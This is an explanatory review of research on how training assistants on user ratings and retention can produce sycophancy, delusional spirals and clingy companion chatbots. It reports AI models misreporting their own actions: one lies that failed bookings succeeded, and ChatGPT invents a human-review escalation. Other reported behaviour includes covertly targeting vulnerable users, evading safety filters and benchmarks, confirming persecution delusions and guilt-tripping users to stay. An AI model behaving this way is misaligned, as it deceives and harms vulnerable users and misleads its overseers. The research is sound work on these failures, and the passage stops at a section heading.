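OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of user ratings contributing to a problem in a widely used assistant. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, then probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

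The model then passed most of its checks. Automated evaluations and A/B tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the A/B tests. No tester explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had no release test for sycophancy, and its safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

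The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it was changing how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily.

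Besides flattering users, the withdrawn model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. Fuelling anger and reinforcing negative emotions make this a case of amplification. None of these behaviours clearly involves alarming users about a danger they had not raised.

The episode is weaker evidence about causes, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of the same model trained with and without the thumbs signal. Memory may also have contributed, since the company had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases. Later results make that plausible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus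 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect.

### Training a model on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues tested what a model learns when it is trained repeatedly on user ratings alone, an experiment that a company could hardly run on its customers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In each round, they collected new conversations, kept the best- and worst-rated ones, and trained the model on them using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). This method makes replies like the good examples more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it does not need two answers to the same prompt.

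There were four settings:

- **Therapy talk.** Users describe a temptation such as drinking, gambling or violence, and rate a reply highly if it supports what they want to do. The model learned to encourage them and stopped mentioning the consequences.
- **Booking assistance.** The model tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails, and users give bad ratings if they hear about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
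- **Action advice.** Users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking or skipping medication. In the simulation, those who try it have a good experience and give better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.
- **Political questions.** Users reveal their opinions through their questions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

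Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of its action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including a 27-billion-parameter model more than three times the size of the Llama model.

Not everyone who talks about an addiction wants encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with only a minority of users rewarding harmful replies. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. One was a 49-year-old IT manager with high blood pressure who wondered whether it was too late to give up smoking. Even when such users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It treated two users differently even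 when they differed only in character. Targeting also emerged when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so the model could learn from other cues.

The researchers then tried to prevent the harm, first by mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could give a developer false confidence. Those tests had often failed to detect the problem even before the safety data was added. For example, when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

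The other approach was to have a second AI model remove harmful conversations before training. The four versions tested included one with a written list of principles and one that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings. The model learned to discourage users from travelling instead, which was harder to detect.

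When the researchers let the model reason privately before replying, its written reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, so the reasoning was not a reliable warning either.

### Do real users reward the same things?

All of these ratings came from simulated users, whose instructions the researchers wrote, and the researchers admit that the action-advice setting is unrealistic. They argue that typical users don't need to behave this way for the result to hold, because 2% of users is enough. That is a good answer to the objection that most people are more sensible. But few people rate replies at all, and the result doesn't show that real vulnerable users would rate harmful replies highly enough and often enough for a model to learn the pattern in training.

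Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people that Jiaxin Wen and colleagues conducted at about the same time. It found that training on human ratings can teach models to convince evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right. Those evaluators were not the models' users, so the models had less opportunity to exploit individual weaknesses.

Later evidence from real users supports part of the simulation's findings. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred a chatbot that told them they had done nothing wrong, and users liked the GPT-4o update, which encouraged impulsive actions. In both cases, users favored a chatbot that told them what they wanted to hear, though neither case involved anything as extreme as the simulated therapist's encouragement of violence.

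Meta's experiment with heart reactions is the closest real counterpart, because the company trained a model to earn a reaction and then counted how often users gave it. Han and colleagues compared three versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each. The more weight training gave to hearts, the more hearts the model received. The version with the highest weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people like to put a heart on a friendly goodbye. This is almost the reverse of attachment pressure, and it would presumably reduce the number of messages sent. Training for ratings can therefore have the opposite effect from training for engagement.

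As in the earlier example of the anxious users, a total such as the number of hearts would not show whether a model had learned to treat a small group badly.

### Reassurance rather than alarm

The Llama model mostly learned to reassure users without justification. It played down the dangers of drugs, smoking and skipping medication, and told travellers that failed bookings had gone through.

That direction partly reflects the choice of settings. Most of the simulated users wanted or were tempted to do something risky, so they liked permissive replies best. None of the four settings centred on someone who was convinced a headache meant a tumour and wanted the assistant to take the fear seriously.

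The booking setting contains a small exception: when the tool failed, the model sometimes asked users whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. It raised this unjustified doubt because a user who gave up the trip would not discover the error and give the model a low rating. This is far milder than a warning about tumours, but it suggests that training on ratings can produce unwarranted worry as well as unwarranted comfort if worry leads to a better rating.

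## When a user is already upset, does an agreeable assistant make it worse?

The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' study mostly rewarded reassurance, but a frightened or suspicious user may want agreement instead. Suppose a user writes that their coworkers go quiet whenever they enter the room and must be planning to push them out. If ratings favour agreement, the best-rated answer may be that the coworkers are plotting. The same preference for agreement that leads an assistant to soothe a smoker could lead it to alarm someone who is already afraid.

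For optimization to cause escalation in this way, the assistant has to agree with what the user fears, the agreement has to strengthen the fear, and users have to rate the conversation well. An assistant can acknowledge a fear without agreeing with it. For example, saying "That sounds exhausting" to a user who is worried about their colleagues doesn't take a view about the colleagues.

People also don't always want to hear that they are right. Someone who asks whether their headache is a tumour usually hopes it isn't, so the pleasing answer is the reassuring one. But someone who has spent months collecting evidence against their colleagues may well want their suspicions confirmed.

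### Persecution stories in ordinary use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as plain coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then used a four-level scale, from "none" to "severe", to rate the risk that each remaining conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, their moral judgments, and their actions, with a separate rating for each. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from a model's summaries of groups of similar conversations. On a test set, over 95% of the ratings came within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

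Severe potential for distorting reality, by confirming delusional beliefs or supplying fabricated information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

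In one group of severe cases, users suspected that somebody was watching or targeting them, and Claude both amplified their suspicions and alarmed them. It answered with phrases such as "CONFIRMED", "SMOKING GUN" and "100% certain", and treated technical glitches and coincidences of timing as proof. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, their suspicions grew into stories of organized stalking by relatives, colleagues or intelligence services. Many asked "am I crazy?", and answering "no" would reassure them about their sanity but also imply that the threat was real.

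In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting reality, Claude mostly went wrong by validating what users already believed, and rarely by inventing facts. In most groups of conversations, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Conversations in which users asked for moral verdicts on other people were more often stable, but they could still be heated. In one group, which included disputes with neighbours, relatives and business opponents, Claude called people "monsters" and praised a confrontational tactic as a "kill shot".

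Sharma and colleagues looked for trends in about 560,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase continued for several months, which a single release would not easily explain. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the increase, since rates also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or better models may have given people fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so that troubling conversations made up more of the rated sample.

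### The ratings, before and after the harm

In the same data, 79.8% of all user ratings were thumbs up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, judgments or actions, and this pattern held across topics.

Thumbs-up rates fell below the baseline when the conversation contained signs that users had acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its moral judgments against their own values. The rates stayed above the baseline when there were signs that users had come to believe something false. This difference is partly a result of the method, because the signs of a regretted action often included the user's regret. But it also makes sense, since a person can notice that a message to an ex-partner was a mistake, whereas someone who now believes in a plot thinks the assistant helped them see it. In Anthropic's summary of the research,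 such users make remarks like "you've opened my eyes".

Ratings therefore seem least able to correct the most important error here. A developer who relied on thumbs-down votes might take a long time to discover that an assistant was reinforcing users' stories of persecution.

The comparison has limits, however. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked the sympathy and only tolerated the conspiracy. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more sceptical assistant. Timing may also explain some of the gap. The share of thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, while risky conversations were becoming more common, so more of them came from later months, when ratings were higher. That alone might put their thumbs-up rate about a percentage point above a baseline averaged over the whole period.

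Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons between answers) favored the same kinds of replies as users. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into distorting a user's beliefs, judgments or actions, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected replies with a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Stronger selection neither raised nor lowered the rate of bad replies by much, whereas selecting on users' raw thumbs ratings might have raised it. In terms of the covariance result, the covariance for the preference model was close to zero on these prompts.

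The test covers much more than emotional escalation. In one example, a tired user who hadn't eaten asked the assistant to decide what to do next. The preference model scored a reply that ordered the user to stop working and eat higher than one that gave the same advice but left the decision to the user. The grader counted the reply that gave the order as the bad one, though it's hard to see how it would upset anyone.

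### A month with ChatGPT

Allan Brooks's transcripts show, at least in part, how a single conversation escalates, which group summaries can't show. Brooks kept the transcripts, which contain more than a million words from nearly a month in 2025, and let Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read them.

*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT led Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. It urged him to warn the National Security Agency and encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield. It also presented signals from his future self as evidence that he could not die. This happened in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering version of GPT-4o, so such a spiral evidently didn't require that version.

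After Brooks realized that none of it was true, he wrote that somebody needed to report the matter to OpenAI immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When Brooks asked whether this was true, ChatGPT insisted that his distress had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag and that it had manually triggered another. When he asked about the report a few hours later, ChatGPT said that there were "multiple critical flags" and that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

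ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot can neither start a human review nor see whether any flags exist. Its answers became more urgent each time Brooks pressed, presumably because he was asking for urgency. They used the language of an emergency while giving him unwarranted reassurance that somebody was dealing with it.

When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team, one reply encouraged him to give problematic responses a thumbs-down. He would have had little reason to do so during the weeks when he believed ChatGPT. But Adler reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him, so the problem was detectable without his feedback.

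### Does the chatbot lead or follow?

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. Most of the conversations whose model could be identified were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled every message, and its labels matched those of the majority of human raters on 78% of a test sample.

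In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. They handled violent thoughts worse than suicidal ones. In response to 69 user messages voicing suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 10%. In response to 82 messages voicing violent thoughts about others, they discouraged violence in only 17% of cases and encouraged the thoughts in a third. Both samples are small, and all of the messages come from people whose conversations had gone badly.

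Even a chatbot that endorses a delusion may have no influence on it. People built delusions around radio and television too, and a person on the way into a psychotic episode might have got there whatever the chatbot wrote. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this with nearly the same logs. They modelled the probability *P* that a user's next message endorses a delusion as

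$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\alpha+\beta_{\text{bot}}\,z_{\text{bot}}+\beta_{\text{user}}\,z_{\text{user}}.$$

Each *z* is a running total of earlier delusional messages from either the chatbot or the user, with older messages counting less. A second equation predicts the chatbot's messages in the same way. Deleting the term for the chatbot's influence on the user made the model fit the logs much worse. It should have made little difference if chatbots only echo their users.

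| Influence | Strength at first (log-odds) | Turns until it halves |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 |

If a typical participant's conversation has had no recent delusional messages, the chance that their next message endorses a delusion is about 5%. One delusional message from the chatbot raises that to about 15% when its effect is at full strength. Users have a far stronger immediate effect on chatbots, but it fades almost at once. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasts longer and was, on average, the largest of the four influences measured (each party's on itself and on the other). Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to cause the sharp rises and chatbots keep them going.

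The researchers caution that this evidence is about prediction and does not prove causation. For example, a user might hint at a belief too vaguely for the labels to catch, the chatbot might spell it out, and the user might then state it openly. The model would count that as influence even if the user had believed it all along. Settling the question would require an experiment that deliberately exposed vulnerable people to a chatbot that encouraged their delusions, which would be unethical.

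Simulated users avoid the ethical problem of experimenting on people who are already upset. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) used a language model to imitate Reddit users from their past posts, and had each simulated user talk with GPT-5 or one of two small open models for 34 turns. Some of the imitated users had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations. Others, matched to them on writing style and activity, had posted in forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. Delusion-related language rose steadily in the first group and stayed level or declined in the second. When the researchers adapted the assistant's replies to how much of this language was appearing, it rose much less in the first group.

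Unlike the chat logs, that last result compares similar users who received different replies. It suggests that the assistant's wording matters, at least when a language model plays the user. But the measure is rather crude. The researchers trained it to tell posts in the first kind of forum from posts in the second, so a conversation that discussed someone's paranoia in more depth, even sensibly, might also score higher.

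### Warm models and sad users

A company might cause this problem while pursuing something that sounds harmless, such as a friendlier assistant. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had a model rewrite the assistant's replies in real conversations to be warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five language models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the models factual and medical questions and tested whether the models would repeat common falsehoods or promote conspiracy theories.

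On plain questions, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the error, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees.

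Training three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same replies mostly left accuracy unchanged or improved it, so the training procedure itself probably did not cause the warm models' loss of accuracy. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception among the smallest, so a developer who relied on those tests could easily miss the loss.

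Ibrahim and colleagues' study is the best experimental evidence that an agreeable manner can lead a model to affirm false beliefs, and that a user's mood can make the effect larger. Sadness increased it, anger made no significant difference, and the study did not test fear. A warm model's wrong answers could also reassure users rather than alarm them, for example by agreeing that a worrying symptom is nothing. The researchers trained for warmth directly rather than for user ratings. Evidence linking ratings to a warmer manner comes from studies like that of Han and colleagues at Meta, whose model became more cheerful when they trained it to earn hearts.

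### Long conversations and role-play

The analysis by Mehta and colleagues found that chatbots strongly influenced their own later messages, which suggests that something besides agreement could also produce these spirals. A language model continues the text it is given, and after a hundred messages about a cosmic mission, the most natural continuation is more of the same.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of conversation length, using conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals. They gave models each conversation up to a certain point and had them write the next reply. With 350 earlier messages from the same conversation added, models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41% of the time, up from 30%. After they accounted for the bad replies that a longer history contains, each additional 100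 messages still raised the rate of delusional content by about 4 points but had no detectable effect on sycophancy. Longer conversations therefore seem to cause harm that agreeableness doesn't explain.

Some models also treat the conversation as fiction. Qwen3.5, one of the tested models, often justified harmful replies as creative writing or role-play in the reasoning it wrote before answering. In one case it wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" the user's love made it alive. Pretraining may be partly responsible, because the data includes a lot of fiction, and in thrillers the character who suspects a conspiracy is usually right.

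Anthropic stresses that users actively seek validation and that reducing sycophancy is "necessary but not sufficient". People with a strong suspicion may talk to an assistant for hours because their friends have stopped agreeing with them. This self-selection explains why distressed people appear so often in the logs, but not why the assistant answers them with "CONFIRMED".

These causes can easily work together, and the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. Nobody in this line of research has taken users who were already upset and compared how a model trained on ratings and the same model trained without them respond. The experiment by Williams and colleagues comes closest, but its users were mostly tempted rather than frightened.

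### Calming effects and newer models

Assistants can also make distressed people feel better. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a generative AI chatbot for therapy, and their symptoms fell significantly compared with those of people on a waiting list. But that chatbot was a therapeutic tool, and a waiting list is a weak comparison. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomized trials of sustained conversations with AI that found no discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing.

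Blunt disagreement isn't an obvious cure either. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, so a stern assistant might lose the user's trust without changing their mind. Clinicians can acknowledge a patient's distress without endorsing the belief behind it. The person with the silent colleagues probably needs a similar response, with sympathy for a miserable week at work and a question about what else might explain the silence.

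Several teams have tested whether models manage this. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested models on 16 scripted cases of 12 turns each. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gave fifteen models the same 30 messages, in which a user slides from mild odd experiences into psychotic thinking. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) used 30 invented characters, each in a delusional and a non-delusional version, to separate the effect of delusion from that of distress. Scripts and invented characters make models easier to compare, but real spirals are stranger and more personal, so *DelusionEval* has the advantage of using real transcripts.

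The table gives the share of replies in that test that contained delusional content. This includes endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient, claiming abilities the model lacks, or talking of mystical awakening.

| Who wrote the reply | Replies with delusional content |
|---|---|
| The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
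| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

Every model did better than the original chatbots, partly because Moore and colleagues chose these passages for the chatbot's bad behavior. A second attempt would therefore look better on average even if the model had not improved. GPT-4o fell from 86% to 50% on its second attempt, so 50% is the fairer benchmark. GPT-5.4 is far below that, and Grok 4.20 is above it. GPT-4o also did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, so progress has not been steady. The test also leaves out the memory of earlier conversations that many products now have, so it may underestimate the problem in practice.

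A model can score low in the table and still do little to help. Qwen3.5-9B produced little delusional content and was the least sycophantic model in the test, but when the conversation turned to suicide or violence, it discouraged harm in 5% of its replies. The original chatbots did so in 25% of theirs, and GPT-5.4 in 63%.

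## Does optimizing for retention make assistants hold on to users?

Allan Brooks's month with ChatGPT would look like a success on most measures of engagement and retention, because he kept coming back for weeks and his transcripts ran to more than a million words. A company that selects models on these measures could reward a spiral like his without noticing. It could also reward attachment pressure, such as a chatbot pleading with a user not to leave. Most of the evidence on attachment pressure comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters.

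### What companies say they measure

OpenAI said in an August 2025 statement that it tracks return visits and doesn't judge ChatGPT by time spent. It reasoned that less time in the product often means it worked, and that people who return daily, weekly or monthly presumably find it useful. The company also expects people to subscribe long term if ChatGPT really helps them. On the day of the statement, it began showing break reminders during long sessions.

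Return visits are probably a better target than time spent in the app. Someone who gets a quick answer and comes back next week with another question raises retention without spending much time there. But a return visit doesn't show why the person came back. They may have found last week's answer useful, or they may feel bad about neglecting a chatbot that claims to miss them. A company that relies on subscriptions also has a strong temptation to raise retention by whatever works, because retention is closely tied to revenue.

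The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their assistants discourage them from trying to hold on to users. But a company with such rules can still choose between two versions of an assistant by counting returning users, and the flattering version of GPT-4o had done well on that measure.

### Chai's experiments

The clearest published case of direct optimization comes from Chai Research, which runs a companion app. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company set out to make its chatbot more engaging. The model, GPT-J, is small and primitive by today's standards, but the method would work with any model.

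The team first fine-tuned GPT-J on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. They then trained a small reward model on millions of replies from past conversations, which were labelled from users' behavior instead of by hand. Under one labelling rule, a reply was good if the user went on to send more messages. Under another, it was good if the user had not pressed the button that asks for a different reply. A third rule required both. At each turn, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app showed the user the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot was not trained on these scores.

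The company measured retention by assigning new users to groups of at least 10,000 and following them for thirty days. The table compares each reward model with using no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
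| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

So a company can raise retention substantially just by choosing among replies. These are relative changes, so a rise of 30.3% would take retention from, say, 10% to 13%. But the rule that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least, so prolonging a conversation and getting the user to return the next month are at least partly different goals. The margins of error on retention, about 4.5 points each, are too wide to rank the last two rows, but the increase in the first row does seem smaller than the others.

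The largest increase in conversation length in the detailed results is 54%, and part of it came from switching to a different chatbot. The abstract gives a figure of up to 70%.

Choosing among sixteen replies instead of four lengthened conversations by about another 14%, but Irvine and colleagues stayed with four to limit cost and delay. Each extra second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3%. Reward models trained on more conversations also did better, and the gains had not levelled off at 24 million examples.

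The team did not measure tone, so these results don't show whether the chosen replies were needier, more dramatic or just better written. In the experiments with star ratings, a reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least two or three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9 or 10%, whereas one that predicted the full four stars had no clear effect. This suggests that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding the best ones. GPT-J probably wrote plenty of bad replies, so much of the gain may have come from filtering out nonsense. A current model writes much less nonsense, so a company that wanted similar gains might have to find them elsewhere, possibly in tone.

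The first labelling rule also favors replies that keep users from leaving. When a user writes "goodnight", a plain "Goodnight!" will usually end the conversation, and the rule then counts it as a bad reply. "Wait, there's something I have to tell you" counts as a good one if the user writes back, whether out of curiosity or annoyance. It is unknown whether Chai's reward model learned to prefer such replies, but the company released its conversations and labels, so others could check.

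### Saying goodbye to a companion

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and two co-authors studied the moment when users say goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, since they can just close the app. Across three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one, and more than half of the longest did.

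They then tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion, and then said it was leaving. Two researchers classified the companion's reply to each goodbye.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

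The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Others pressed the user to answer a question or hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the companion described physically holding the user back or refused to let them go. These replies came after four exchanges in a fresh conversation, so the behavior did not require a long history with the user.

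Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that sold premium features, although it is the only company known to have selected replies for continued conversation. This doesn't show that the method is harmless. The audit came about two years after the published experiments, and Chai may have changed its system in the meantime. The other companies may also have optimized harder without publishing anything. But the result is evidence against the view that optimizing for conversation length inevitably makes assistants try to keep users from leaving.

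### Who stays, and why

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for fifteen minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six fixed messages, five modelled on replies from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people only read such an exchange and reported, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

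| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent after the goodbye | Messages sent after it | Intent to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
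| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The most effective by far was the promise of one more thing, which relies on people's fear of missing out. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

Curiosity explained the effect of the reply that promised a secret. Anger helped explain why people wrote more messages after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, a pattern consistent with short bursts of protest. Guilt explained none of the increases, though several of the replies seem designed to produce it. The researchers had expected this, because guilt usually requires a closer relationship than people can form in 15 minutes. A companion that someone has talked to every evening for a year might produce a lot of guilt.

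The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and over 40% did so politely or otherwise softened their exit. One told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too." Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". A reward signal based on the number of messages would count both replies as engagement.

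The effect on total use is probably small. If 12% of conversations contain a farewell and a teasing reply adds 82 seconds each time, the average conversation becomes about ten seconds longer. The effect may also fade with repetition. Jessie used the tactic only once, on people who had never talked to her before, and someone who hears "one more thing" every night may stop responding to it.

### Clinging is costly, but teasing is cheap

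The last column of the table matters most for retention. The arm-grabbing and the pleading made people much more inclined to give up the app. They also made people more likely to warn others about it, hold the company liable and think it deserved a lawsuit. The fear-of-missing-out message raised none of these, though people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral one.

A company that optimized for messages or minutes would therefore have a reason to keep all five tactics. One that optimized for retention would presumably drop the pleading and the arm-grabbing, because they drive people away, but keep the teaser, which works much like Upworthy's headlines. Optimizing for retention may thus protect users from the crudest attachment pressure but not from the kind they mind least.

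This is still a guess about what optimization would do. People read one short exchange with a fictional company's app and said what they intended to do, but nobody measured who actually left. Some people will stay with a clingy app after saying they would quit, and some who enjoyed the teaser will still leave.

### Did optimization cause the clinging?

The farewell study by De Freitas and colleagues does not establish whether the assistants held on to users because of optimization for retention, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning.

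Assistants could plausibly hold on to users for reasons that involve no reward signal. Novels and films are full of lovers who beg each other not to go, and a model trained on them can easily write similar scenes. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters. Users create many of the characters on such apps, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will act jealous. Even so, new users are more likely to meet popular characters, so users' choices exert some selection pressure.

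Companies can also deliberately make chatbots seem needy. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes chatbots programmed to seem as if they need the user to come back every day, and apps that unlock new abilities for people who use them more often. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) quotes a message warning of the loss of "the love we shared" and "the memories we have together". A person, rather than a model, could have written that message.

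Flourish, the app with no manipulative replies, is a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium features at the time. The absence of manipulation could be explained by its weaker commercial incentives, but also by its different purpose or character, and a single app can't separate these explanations. A much better test would compare how a chatbot replies to goodbyes with and without the reward model in an experiment like Chai's. Any company that runs such experiments already has the data.

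### A month with a friendlier model

Attachment can also build up gradually, without a dramatic goodbye. The best experiment on this is in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers found a direction in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user through things like humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest. By adding or subtracting different amounts of this direction, they made five versions of the model, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (extremely warm). They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each, for five to ten minutes of conversation every weekday for four weeks.

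In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. They never found the warm versions more helpful. Yet people who used the warm versions felt 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future.

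Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking". They conclude that ratings collected in a first conversation, the usual kind in training, overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm model later. Optimizing for a slower measure, such as retention, might not fix this, because retention measures whether people come back, and people can come back to something they enjoy less than they used to. If wanting outlasts liking, a company that switches from ratings to retention could keep rewarding the warm model after its users have come to enjoy it less. The trial can't confirm this, because participants had agreed to talk to the model every weekday whether they wanted to or not.

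The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, and 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. Individual trends are noisy, so some people will fall into that group by chance, and comparing the versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more ended up in that group.

Attachment and appeal peaked at a warmth setting of 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Similarly, the neediest replies in the farewell experiments made people want to quit. This suggests that optimization would stop at moderate warmth. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28, which is below the peak. The researchers suggest that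 training on short-term preferences may explain why models became so sociable, but the trend alone can't show the cause.

Using a warm model for a month had no discernible effect on people's emotional or social health. Talking about emotional subjects rather than politics left people very slightly worse off, by 0.06 standard deviations.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT

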